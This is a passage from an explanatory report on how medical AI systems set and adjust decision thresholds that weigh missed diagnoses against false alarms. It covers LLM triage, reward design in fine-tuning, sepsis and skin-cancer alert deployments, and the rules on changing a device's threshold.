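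Eight of the 12 models were within the range of variation among the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled the options, the highest-ranked value changed for six models. The comparison with physicians was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from them.

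Most models were also consistent, giving the same answer in at least nine of ten repetitions for most cases, including cases that split the physicians almost evenly. Their explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides. A patient who reads such an explanation may not realise that the same model would give nearly everyone in that situation the same advice.

Kohane's 2024 triage experiment suggests a way to measure whether a model can adopt someone's priorities as a whole. His Alignment Compliance Index measures how effectively an attempt at alignment, such as showing a model examples of a doctor's choices, brings the model's choices closer to the doctor's. The three models he tested differed greatly, and some whose choices had matched the doctor's well at first matched them less well after the attempt. Small changes in the target preferences also changed which model ranked best. These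 models are now old, but the before-and-after comparison would be just as useful for new ones because it can show when an instruction makes the match worse.

### Building the ratio in with rewards

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model by training it further. Developers can fine-tune a model with rewards that penalize one type of error more than the other. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same case, a formula gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

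*Skin-R1* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a model that diagnoses skin conditions from pictures. An answer earns 1 point for the right format, up to 0.75 for the diagnosis and 0.25 for correctly classifying the lesion as benign, malignant or precancerous. Calling a melanoma benign loses the same 0.25 points as calling a mole malignant. This part of the reward therefore weights these two errors 1:1, although it may look like a safeguard against missed cancer.

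Training raised the average accuracy of this classification from 37% to 69%. But a medical model biased towards answering "benign" reached 66%, so accuracy is a poor measure of missed cancers. The team leaves analysing errors by severity to future work.

It seems easy to make this reward unequal. If calling a malignant lesion benign cost 1 point instead of earning 0, the difference between right and wrong would be 1.25 points for a malignant lesion and 0.25 for a benign one, a ratio of 5:1. But standard GRPO, which *Skin-R1* uses, rescales the rewards within each group of answers:

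advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training uses the advantage instead of the reward. Suppose the model gives eight answers for a melanoma, six "malignant" and two "benign", that are otherwise identical. With the original reward, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. With the larger penalty, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty.

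All the answers in a group concern one picture with one true diagnosis, so the division removes the difference between a heavily penalised error on one picture and a lightly penalised error on another. If the answers differ only in category, training still pushes the model towards a threshold of 50%, however large the penalty for a missed melanoma. When other parts of the reward vary too, the penalty keeps some of its effect. Developers can avoid the problem by leaving out the division or by showing the model each melanoma five times as often as each mole.

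Even before any rescaling, the penalties alone can give a misleading ratio, as they did in the invented reward table. *MedGuardBench* (2026) trains models to flag content that is unsafe for a particular patient. It subtracts 1 point for calling an unsafe case safe and 0.3 for each false flag, so the ratio of the penalties is about 3.3:1. But correct answers also earn points. For an unsafe case with one decisive problem, a perfect answer earns 2.5 points and a miss loses about 1, a difference of about 3.5. For a safe case, a perfect answer earns 2 points and an answer with one false flag loses 0.3, a difference of 2.3. Leaving aside small bonuses, the ratio of these differences is about 1.5:1.

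Some reward numbers do not represent anyone's preference. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) gives a correct diagnosis a weight of 5 and treatment a weight of 3 because this combination performed best among the several that the researchers tried. That is a reasonable way to train a capable model, but the weights are not a judgement that diagnosis matters more than treatment.

Other objectives imply a ratio that changes with the patients. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) uses an automated search instead of reinforcement learning and scores each candidate program by

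0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × share of emergencies caught

A false alarm lowers only the accuracy term, while a missed emergency lowers both terms. If emergencies make up a share s of the cases, a missed emergency counts 1 + 0.15/(0.85 × s) times as much as a false alarm. That is 2.8 times as much if 10% of patients are emergencies and 9.8 times as much if 2% are. As with the Youden index, two hospitals that use the same formula would weigh the two errors differently if their shares of emergencies differed.

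The best way to test a reward is to measure the trained model's operating point. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) comes close to doing this with a model that describes CT scans. Reinforcement learning raised the model's recall (another name for sensitivity) from 13% to 38% and its precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) from 35% to 41%. When the researchers then changed the balance between two parts of the reward, emphasising one part gave the best precision and emphasising the other gave the best recall.

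Rewards can therefore move the operating point of a medical language model. To show that rewards can implement a chosen preference, researchers would have to get a ratio from clinicians or patients, train the model, and check whether its decisions match that ratio on new cases. They could also put a different ratio in each training prompt and reward the model according to it, much as Tempo learned from many pairs of weights. If that worked, the model would follow stated ratios more exactly and would not need retraining for each one.

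### Prompt, external threshold or fine-tuning

Instead of asking the language model for a decision, a developer can ask only for the risk and let ordinary software apply the threshold.

| Method | How to change the ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in the prompt | Edit the prompt | The model may follow it only partly, or react to the wording |
| Threshold on the stated risk | Change one number | The stated risks may be inaccurate |
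| Fine-tuning with unequal rewards | Retrain, unless training covered many ratios | The trained ratio may differ from the intended one |

For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to send someone to hospital, an external threshold looks best on present evidence. It works the same way for every patient, and a clinician can check it without guessing how the model interpreted a sentence. Most models in the triage study were poorly calibrated, so the formula 1/(1 + r) would often give the wrong threshold. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest using cases reviewed by local clinicians to choose the threshold. If a model estimates a 30% chance of an emergency for patients of whom only 10% are emergencies, a hospital with a ratio of 9:1 should set the threshold at 30% instead of the 10% given by the formula.

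The published figures for this method are probably too favourable, because each threshold was chosen and evaluated on the same cases, and the 64 emergencies in the main comparison were variants of only four descriptions. If a hospital reviewed 300 cases and 10% were emergencies, it would have only 30 emergencies, and missing one would lower the measured sensitivity by more than 3 percentage points.

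The method also requires asking the model for the probability of an emergency, rather than its confidence in its advice. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence in their own advice. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies, so no threshold on confidence would have caught any of them. *ELICITED* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did report lower confidence when they seriously underestimated the urgency of a case. Even so, a model can be quite sure that a patient should stay at home and still put the risk of an emergency at 4%, which is too high for a hospital with a ratio of 100:1.

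A developer could also combine the methods by giving the model an accurate risk and letting it decide. Yamin and colleagues found in diagnostic tasks that this changed the models' apparent preferences as well as their information. The models deferred less often, as if deferring now carried a higher penalty, but their decisions became much more consistent. With its own estimate in the prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning acted in line with a single set of penalties in every case. A developer who wants a particular ratio would still do better to let the software decide and have the model explain the decision.

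Prompts are more useful when the choice involves many treatments or patient wishes that nobody has put a number on. They also suit conversations. Of the free-form answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made urgent care depend on something the model did not yet know, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. A threshold applied to the first message would not account for the next reply, just as a threshold applied to a single photograph of a mole does not account for the option of looking again in three months.

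Fine-tuning makes most sense when the model is not good enough at the task, since it can improve both the model's ability and its balance of errors.

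## Setting and changing the threshold in a working clinic

A hospital that has agreed on a cost ratio of 9:1 can work out its threshold, 10%, before it buys any software. Developers seldom choose thresholds this way. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists how nine studies chose their operating points. Three matched a human reader's specificity, two maximised the Youden index, and four used a cut-off recommended by the vendor or built into the model. None based its choice on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Even a threshold based on that comparison has to work in a clinic with its own mix of patients, a limited number of appointments and staff who have their own thresholds.

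### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose a calibrated model sorts people into three groups, with cancer risks of 1%, 20% and 60%, and flags everyone above 10%. A specialist clinic sees 500, 200 and 300 people from these groups, and a general practice sees 900, 90 and 10.

| Per 1,000 people | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 225 | 33 |
| Alerts | 500 | 100 |
| True alerts | 220 | 24 |
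| False alerts | 280 | 76 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 56% | 76% |

The 10% threshold is right in both places, because a person with a 20% risk has as much to gain from a biopsy in either. But the doctors in the general practice see three false alerts for every true one and may ask for a higher threshold. Raising it above 20% would leave 18 more of the practice's 33 cancers unflagged.

If the model is calibrated, the threshold limits the share of alerts that are false. Everyone flagged at a 10% threshold has at least a 10% risk, so in the long run no more than 90% of alerts can be false. A higher long-run share means that the model overstates the risk.

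*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the study looked up the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each system. Hospitals can use the same simple check on a score they have bought.

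| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

In every column, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis is below the threshold score. A score of 37 at Emory therefore cannot mean a 37% risk, and 1/(1 + r) would give the wrong cut-off. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients.

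In the general practice example, each person's estimated risk stayed correct and only the mix of people changed. Disease can also become rarer among people with the same model inputs, and then the estimates are too high. If half the patients in the training data had the disease but only 5% do in the clinic, the odds in every estimate need to be divided by 19, provided that sick and healthy patients otherwise look as they did before. A stated risk of 50% then means an actual risk of 5%, and the 10% threshold corresponds to a stated risk of 68%.

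When a system gives only a yes-or-no output, the share of its alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* tested software for detecting blocked brain arteries in a group where 66% of patients had one, and 92% of its alerts were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 71.5% of alerts would be correct if 30% of patients had a blockage, and about 24% if 5% did.

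Some hospitals may want different thresholds for different groups of patients. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* derives them separately for inpatients and outpatients, by weighing the gain in sensitivity against the additional alerts. Separate thresholds make sense if the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group, or if a false alarm does more harm in one of them. If neither is true, using two thresholds means treating the same missed pneumonia as worse in one group than in the other.

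### Three hundred appointments

A clinic receives 10,000 referrals but can see only 300 people. If everyone stands to gain and lose equally, the fairest use of a calibrated model is to invite the 300 people at highest risk. The threshold is then the lowest risk among those invited, however much weight people give to missed cancers. The figures below are invented.

| Appointments | Risk of the last person invited | Implied cost ratio |
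|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33% | 2:1 |
| 300 | 20% | 4:1 |
| 800 | 10% | 9:1 |
| 1,600 | 5% | 19:1 |

If the clinicians hold to a 9:1 ratio, they should see 800 people. With only 300 appointments, they turn away 500 people whose risks are between 10% and 20%. At an average risk of 14%, 70 of those people have cancer. If referrals double and the mix stays the same, the 300 appointments go to the top 1.5% instead of the top 3%, and the implied ratio falls to 2:1 even though the clinicians' preferences haven't changed. At the original number of referrals, a clinic with 1,600 appointments and the same 9:1 ratio should leave half of them empty or use them for something else.

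The implied ratio is still useful to know. A manager who sees 4:1 where the clinicians wanted 9:1 can quantify what another doctor would achieve. This is hard to do if the vendor's cut-off already includes an undisclosed adjustment for the shortage of doctors.

Projects often set thresholds by workload. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an emergency department alert that finds patients who might start treatment for opioid addiction. Few staff were free to check each patient, so the team considered the expected alerts per shift and chose a threshold with few false positives. It also used simple rules, such as whether an ambulance crew had given an overdose antidote, to help find patients who scored below the threshold. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the team had aimed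 for a sensitivity of 80% but accepted 76%, choosing a cut-off of 5% to avoid tiring staff with alerts. An earlier alert at the same hospital had raised so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it.

Stanford Hospital's alert for patients who are getting worse had a cut-off of 65 out of 100. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the hospital chose it because it gave the best balance of precision and recall in a local test, with both at 20%. So the alert caught one deterioration in five, and four out of five alerts were false. If risk rises with the score, a patient right at the cut-off had a risk below 20%, so the hospital was implicitly accepting more than four false alerts to catch one more deterioration. That may be reasonable when the alert prompts a bedside check, but balancing precision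 and recall doesn't show that it is.

### Too many alerts

The workload can also change while the threshold stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted alerts from the first version of the Epic model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Fierce Healthcare reports that daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35%, which works out to 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

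The model may have been inaccurate for patients with a new disease, but many of the additional alerts may also have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. In that case, the 2.2-fold rise is what a calibrated model with a fixed threshold should produce. Either way, the hospital needs enough nurses to respond to the alerts.

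The burden of false alerts looks heavier when counted by prediction than by patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, at a cut-off of 25, 14.5% of the patients flagged by the newer Epic model later developed sepsis. But the model recalculates its score repeatedly, and counted by prediction, only about 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can therefore avoid many interruptions without changing the threshold, for example by silencing repeat alerts about a patient for eight hours, as Wong and colleagues did in a simulation.

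Raising the threshold causes more missed cases. *Effectiveness of tuning an artificial intelligence algorithm for cerebral aneurysm diagnosis* reports the effect of adjusting software that marks possible aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on brain scans. False marks fell from 2.06 to 0.99 per scan, or from about 20,600 to 9,900 per 10,000 scans. Sensitivity fell from 96.5% to 90%, so the share of aneurysms missed nearly tripled, from 3.5% to 10%, though the paper calls the decline minimal. Whether 10,700 fewer false marks justify the extra misses depends on how many people had aneurysms. If 5% did, the change missed about 33 more, or one for roughly every 330 false marks avoided. A radiologist can dismiss a false mark in seconds, so avoiding 330 of them may or may not justify missing one more aneurysm.

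A threshold can be too high without anyone noticing, because nobody complains about alerts that never appear. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a research system for predicting deterioration within 12 hours that originally used a threshold of 0.72, chosen without any derivation. Only 621 of 160,748 test periods exceeded it, and the system caught 4.3% of the periods it should have flagged. The developers then derived a threshold of 0.153, which caught 35.2%, with 27.9% of alerts correct. On the original test periods, that would mean roughly 8,900 alerts instead of 621. The new threshold maximises F1, a statistic that combines precision and sensitivity, so no clinician chose the trade-off it implies, in which a missed deterioration counts about 5.5 times as much as a false alert.

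Some alerts are accurate but unnecessary because staff already know about the problem or expect it. In a maternity unit's warning system, a single abnormal reading set off too many alerts, so the unit began to require two abnormal readings and a gap of 30 minutes between alerts. Nurses answered 52% of the 2,643 alerts in *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* by recording that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes a cancer centre that collects symptom reports from patients at home. Its teams debated the alert thresholds many times after launch and switched off some alerts for the first days after surgery, when pain is normal.

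### Counting caution twice

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research finding that false alarms typically damage users' trust less than misses do, which gives designers a reason to make warning systems cautious. But the clinician who receives the warning may also be cautious, and the two safety margins then multiply, as they do when a clinic lowers the threshold of a model already trained with weights that favor caution.

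If a vendor triples the odds in every estimate as a safety margin and a doctor acts when the screen shows 10%, the true threshold is 3.6%. Together they act as if the ratio were 27:1, although the vendor wanted 3:1 and the doctor 9:1.

The same thing happens without any hidden margin if a patient is recalled whenever either the AI or the doctor is suspicious. Take 1,000 people, 50 of whom have cancer, and suppose the AI and the doctor each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Each alone finds 45 cancers and raises 190 false alarms. If their errors are independent, the two together find 49.5 cancers and raise 342 false alarms. That is about 34 more false alarms for each additional cancer, which few people who had set both thresholds at 9:1 would want.

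The gain is probably even smaller in practice, because tumours that are hard for a radiologist to see tend to be hard for the AI too. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) found that calculations treating the two readings as independent did not match how radiologists and an AI performed together on real mammograms.

The remedy is to decide who adds the margin. If the software shows a calibrated probability, the doctor can apply the whole ratio herself, but if it shows only a flag, she needs to know the level of risk that triggers it.

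### Do doctors follow the setting?

Measuring how a threshold affects a doctor's final decision requires changing only the threshold. The study with 89 dermatologists compared two different models, so it could not isolate this effect. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) came much closer in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, which tested one AI at two settings. Six radiologists in Japan read chest X-rays from 375 patients in separate sessions for each setting. In each session, they read every image first alone and then with the AI. The sessions were a month apart and in random order, and the radiologists did not know which setting they had.

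The main results concern opacities, which are nodules, masses and other dense areas in the lung.

| | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the AI alone | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| Specificity of the AI alone | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| Radiologists' specificity before seeing the AI | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Radiologists' specificity with the AI | 52.3% | 57.3% |

Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the setting influenced the radiologists because the bottom row differs, 52.3% against 57.3%, but most of this difference existed before the radiologists saw the AI's marks. In 1,416 readings per setting of patients without opacities, the AI added 36 false positives with the sensitive setting and 25 with the specific setting. The setting therefore accounts for 11 readings, or 0.8 percentage points, even though the AI's specificity differed by almost 16 points between settings. The gain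 in detection was 27 more correct readings out of 834 with either setting.

These radiologists seem to have ignored most of the additional marks, which should reassure anyone who fears that doctors copy the AI. But a hospital may not be able to change its recall rate much by adjusting the AI's threshold, since the doctors' own thresholds may hardly move. One experiment with six readers cannot show how general this is, and more experienced or more hurried doctors may respond differently.

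Another experiment suggests that an AI can shift readers' thresholds a long way when the setting has already shifted them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The AI was calibrated to behave like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
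|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Without the AI, the radiologists recalled far more women than in original screening. This is sensible if half the women have cancer, because a faint shadow is then much more likely to be a tumour. The AI moved their decisions back towards those of ordinary screening. They missed 23 more cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms, or about three false alarms avoided for each additional missed cancer. By most people's values, that was a bad trade-off in this group. In a screening programme where 0.5% of women have cancer, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would avoid about 600 false alarms for each additional missed cancer, which many people would accept.

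The experiment tested only one AI threshold, so it cannot show how much of the shift came from the threshold and how much from useful information. But it does show that a threshold tested on an enriched set of images may produce quite different decisions in the clinic.

### Skin cancer triage in the NHS

Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), made by the British company Skin Analytics, identifies patients with suspicious skin lesions who can leave the urgent cancer pathway of the National Health Service (NHS). Staff photograph each lesion through a dermatoscope, and DERM assigns it to one of seven categories. If DERM classifies every lesion as benign, the patient is eligible for discharge.

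*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the technology's use at two NHS trusts, which run hospitals. The thresholds were set to reach a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and two precancerous conditions. Local clinical teams agreed what should happen to each category of lesion. The paper, some of whose authors worked for the company behind the technology, does not identify who chose the sensitivity targets, give a cost ratio, or mention patients helping to set the targets.

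A sensitivity target does not settle the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. In April 2022 the company's second version replaced the first, with the same targets. Specificity for benign lesions rose from 41–49% to 70–73%, depending on the hospital. The second version labelled all 76 melanomas correctly, compared with 165 of 173 for the first. But sensitivity for all lesions that needed referral, including precancerous ones, fell from 93% to 87% at one hospital and from 95% to 90% at the other. Part of the gain in specificity may therefore come from a less cautious setting for milder conditions rather than a better model.

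During this period, a dermatologist working with the company checked every proposed discharge and could send the patient on to the hospital.

| | Discharges proposed by DERM | Overturned | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 |
| Second version | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 |

With the first version, the check led to about 48 hospital reviews of patients without cancer for each cancer it caught. With the second, it led to 734 reviews and caught no cancers. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the check can be dropped. The team's later *Response* to a critical commentary reports that DERM stayed above its targets in about 30,000 lesions across 11 NHS sites.

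Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in an independent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. They followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a trust in north-west England, starting in November 2024. Human reviewers looked at 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis and sent 80 to a clinic. Four lesions that DERM had called benign were cancers (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas), and those patients would have been sent home without the human review.

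That is 19 appointments without a cancer for each cancer found, plus the time to review all 311. Anyone who thinks missing such a cancer is more than about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment has a case for keeping the check. Three of the four cancers were a kind that rarely spreads, which weakens the case somewhat. The full number of missed cancers is unknown in both studies, because patients whom both DERM and the reviewer discharged did not have a biopsy.

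Earnshaw and colleagues also report a specificity of 21%, compared with 61% for dermatologists. The 21% comes from biopsied lesions, which exclude the benign ones that are easy to recognize, so it is not comparable with the 70–73% above.

DERM's labels can lead doctors to add caution that its threshold already includes. DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis that crosses its threshold, even if another is more likely. At the larger hospital in the earlier study, only 58 of the 540 lesions (11%) that the second version labelled "melanoma" were melanomas. A dermatologist who takes the label as the most likely diagnosis, and then adds her usual margin of caution, will remove too many moles. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign" instead, but a "malignant" label on a lesion with an 11% risk could mislead her just as much. Showing the 11% risk would be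 better.

### Borderline lesions and human review

Jones, Calanzani and colleagues (2025), in *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, interviewed 29 people about AI for skin cancer in general practice. Patients and members of the public cared most that the AI should not miss cancers. General practitioners (GPs) cared most about melanoma, and some health professionals feared that a system with low specificity would overwhelm already strained services. Dermatologists thought that recognising common harmless lesions might be a safer aim and lead to fewer needless referrals.

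All groups found it hard to say where the line between benign and malignant should be. One dermatologist imagined a report of an 80% or a 20% chance of melanoma and asked what the cut-off for referral would be. A nurse practitioner proposed involving a clinician whenever the system was less than 70% sure, but called the number arbitrary. That rule would let the system dismiss a lesion with a 29% chance of cancer without involving a clinician, so benign and malignant verdicts need different confidence thresholds.

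Several people suggested three bands instead of two, with lesions near the threshold checked again either immediately or in a few months. Venkatesh, Raza and Kvedar (2023), in *AI-based skin cancer detection*, recommend a middle band for a different reason. A Dutch insurer offered its members a free skin cancer app that gave a high-risk rating even to precancerous spots that were very unlikely to become cancer. Among 18,960 users, 5.9% made claims for benign lesions, compared with 1.7% of similar people without the app, and yearly costs per person were €64.97 compared with €43.09. People who download such an app may already be worried about a mole, so the app's threshold may not explain the whole difference.

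The cost ratio can also set the width of the middle band. Take a ratio of 9:1 and a human reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% on any patient. If a review costs one tenth as much as a false alarm, the expected costs for a patient with risk p are

Dismiss: 9 × p

Review: 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7 × p

Act: 1 − p

Review has the lowest expected loss for predicted probabilities between 3.6% and 41%. If reviewers are scarce and each review carries a loss of 0.4, the band shrinks to between 7% and 24%. A hospital that keeps the same band after losing two radiologists would therefore send too many cases to review.

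*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* applies this design to mammograms. The AI alone decides the clearest negative and positive cases, and a radiologist reads the rest. When the AI is much better than the radiologists, this performs substantially better than radiologists alone, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes how to use safety targets to set the band of cases that humans review, called the "Gray Zone". Of two cancer screening algorithms on the American market, the one with the better overall performance was less safe under the strictest targets.

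### Who may change the setting

Earnshaw and colleagues write that DERM can be adjusted to each trust's preference, and American hospitals choose their own cut-offs for sepsis alerts. But Tomiyama and colleagues warn that freely adjustable thresholds are a problem for regulators, because a manufacturer must validate a device's performance under controlled conditions. If a threshold hasn't been tested, the detector's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold are, in effect, unknown.

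In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. Moving a cancer detector's threshold could easily have such an effect. If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan in advance, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission. Under the FDA's August 2025 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. It may allow different changes at different sites.

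A hospital or doctor can use any setting the authorised device offers. Some clinical software falls outside these rules if it does not analyse images or signals and lets clinicians check the basis of its advice themselves.

In the European Union, the manufacturer is likewise responsible for showing that the device performs as intended. It may need approval from the notified body, the organisation that certified the device, before making a significant change. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a hospital that modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. Choosing among settings that the manufacturer has validated and described in the instructions should not count as such a modification, but altering the software to reach another threshold could. Under the EU's AI Act, whose duties for medical devices do not yet apply, a "substantial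 modification" requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider foresaw and had assessed at the outset does not count as one.

Under both systems, a clinic's freedom to change the threshold therefore depends largely on what the manufacturer first sought approval for. If the device was approved only to give a yes-or-no flag at 10%, a woman who wants to act at 5% needs a change to the device, but she and her doctor can apply her threshold without that change if the device was approved to report a calibrated probability.
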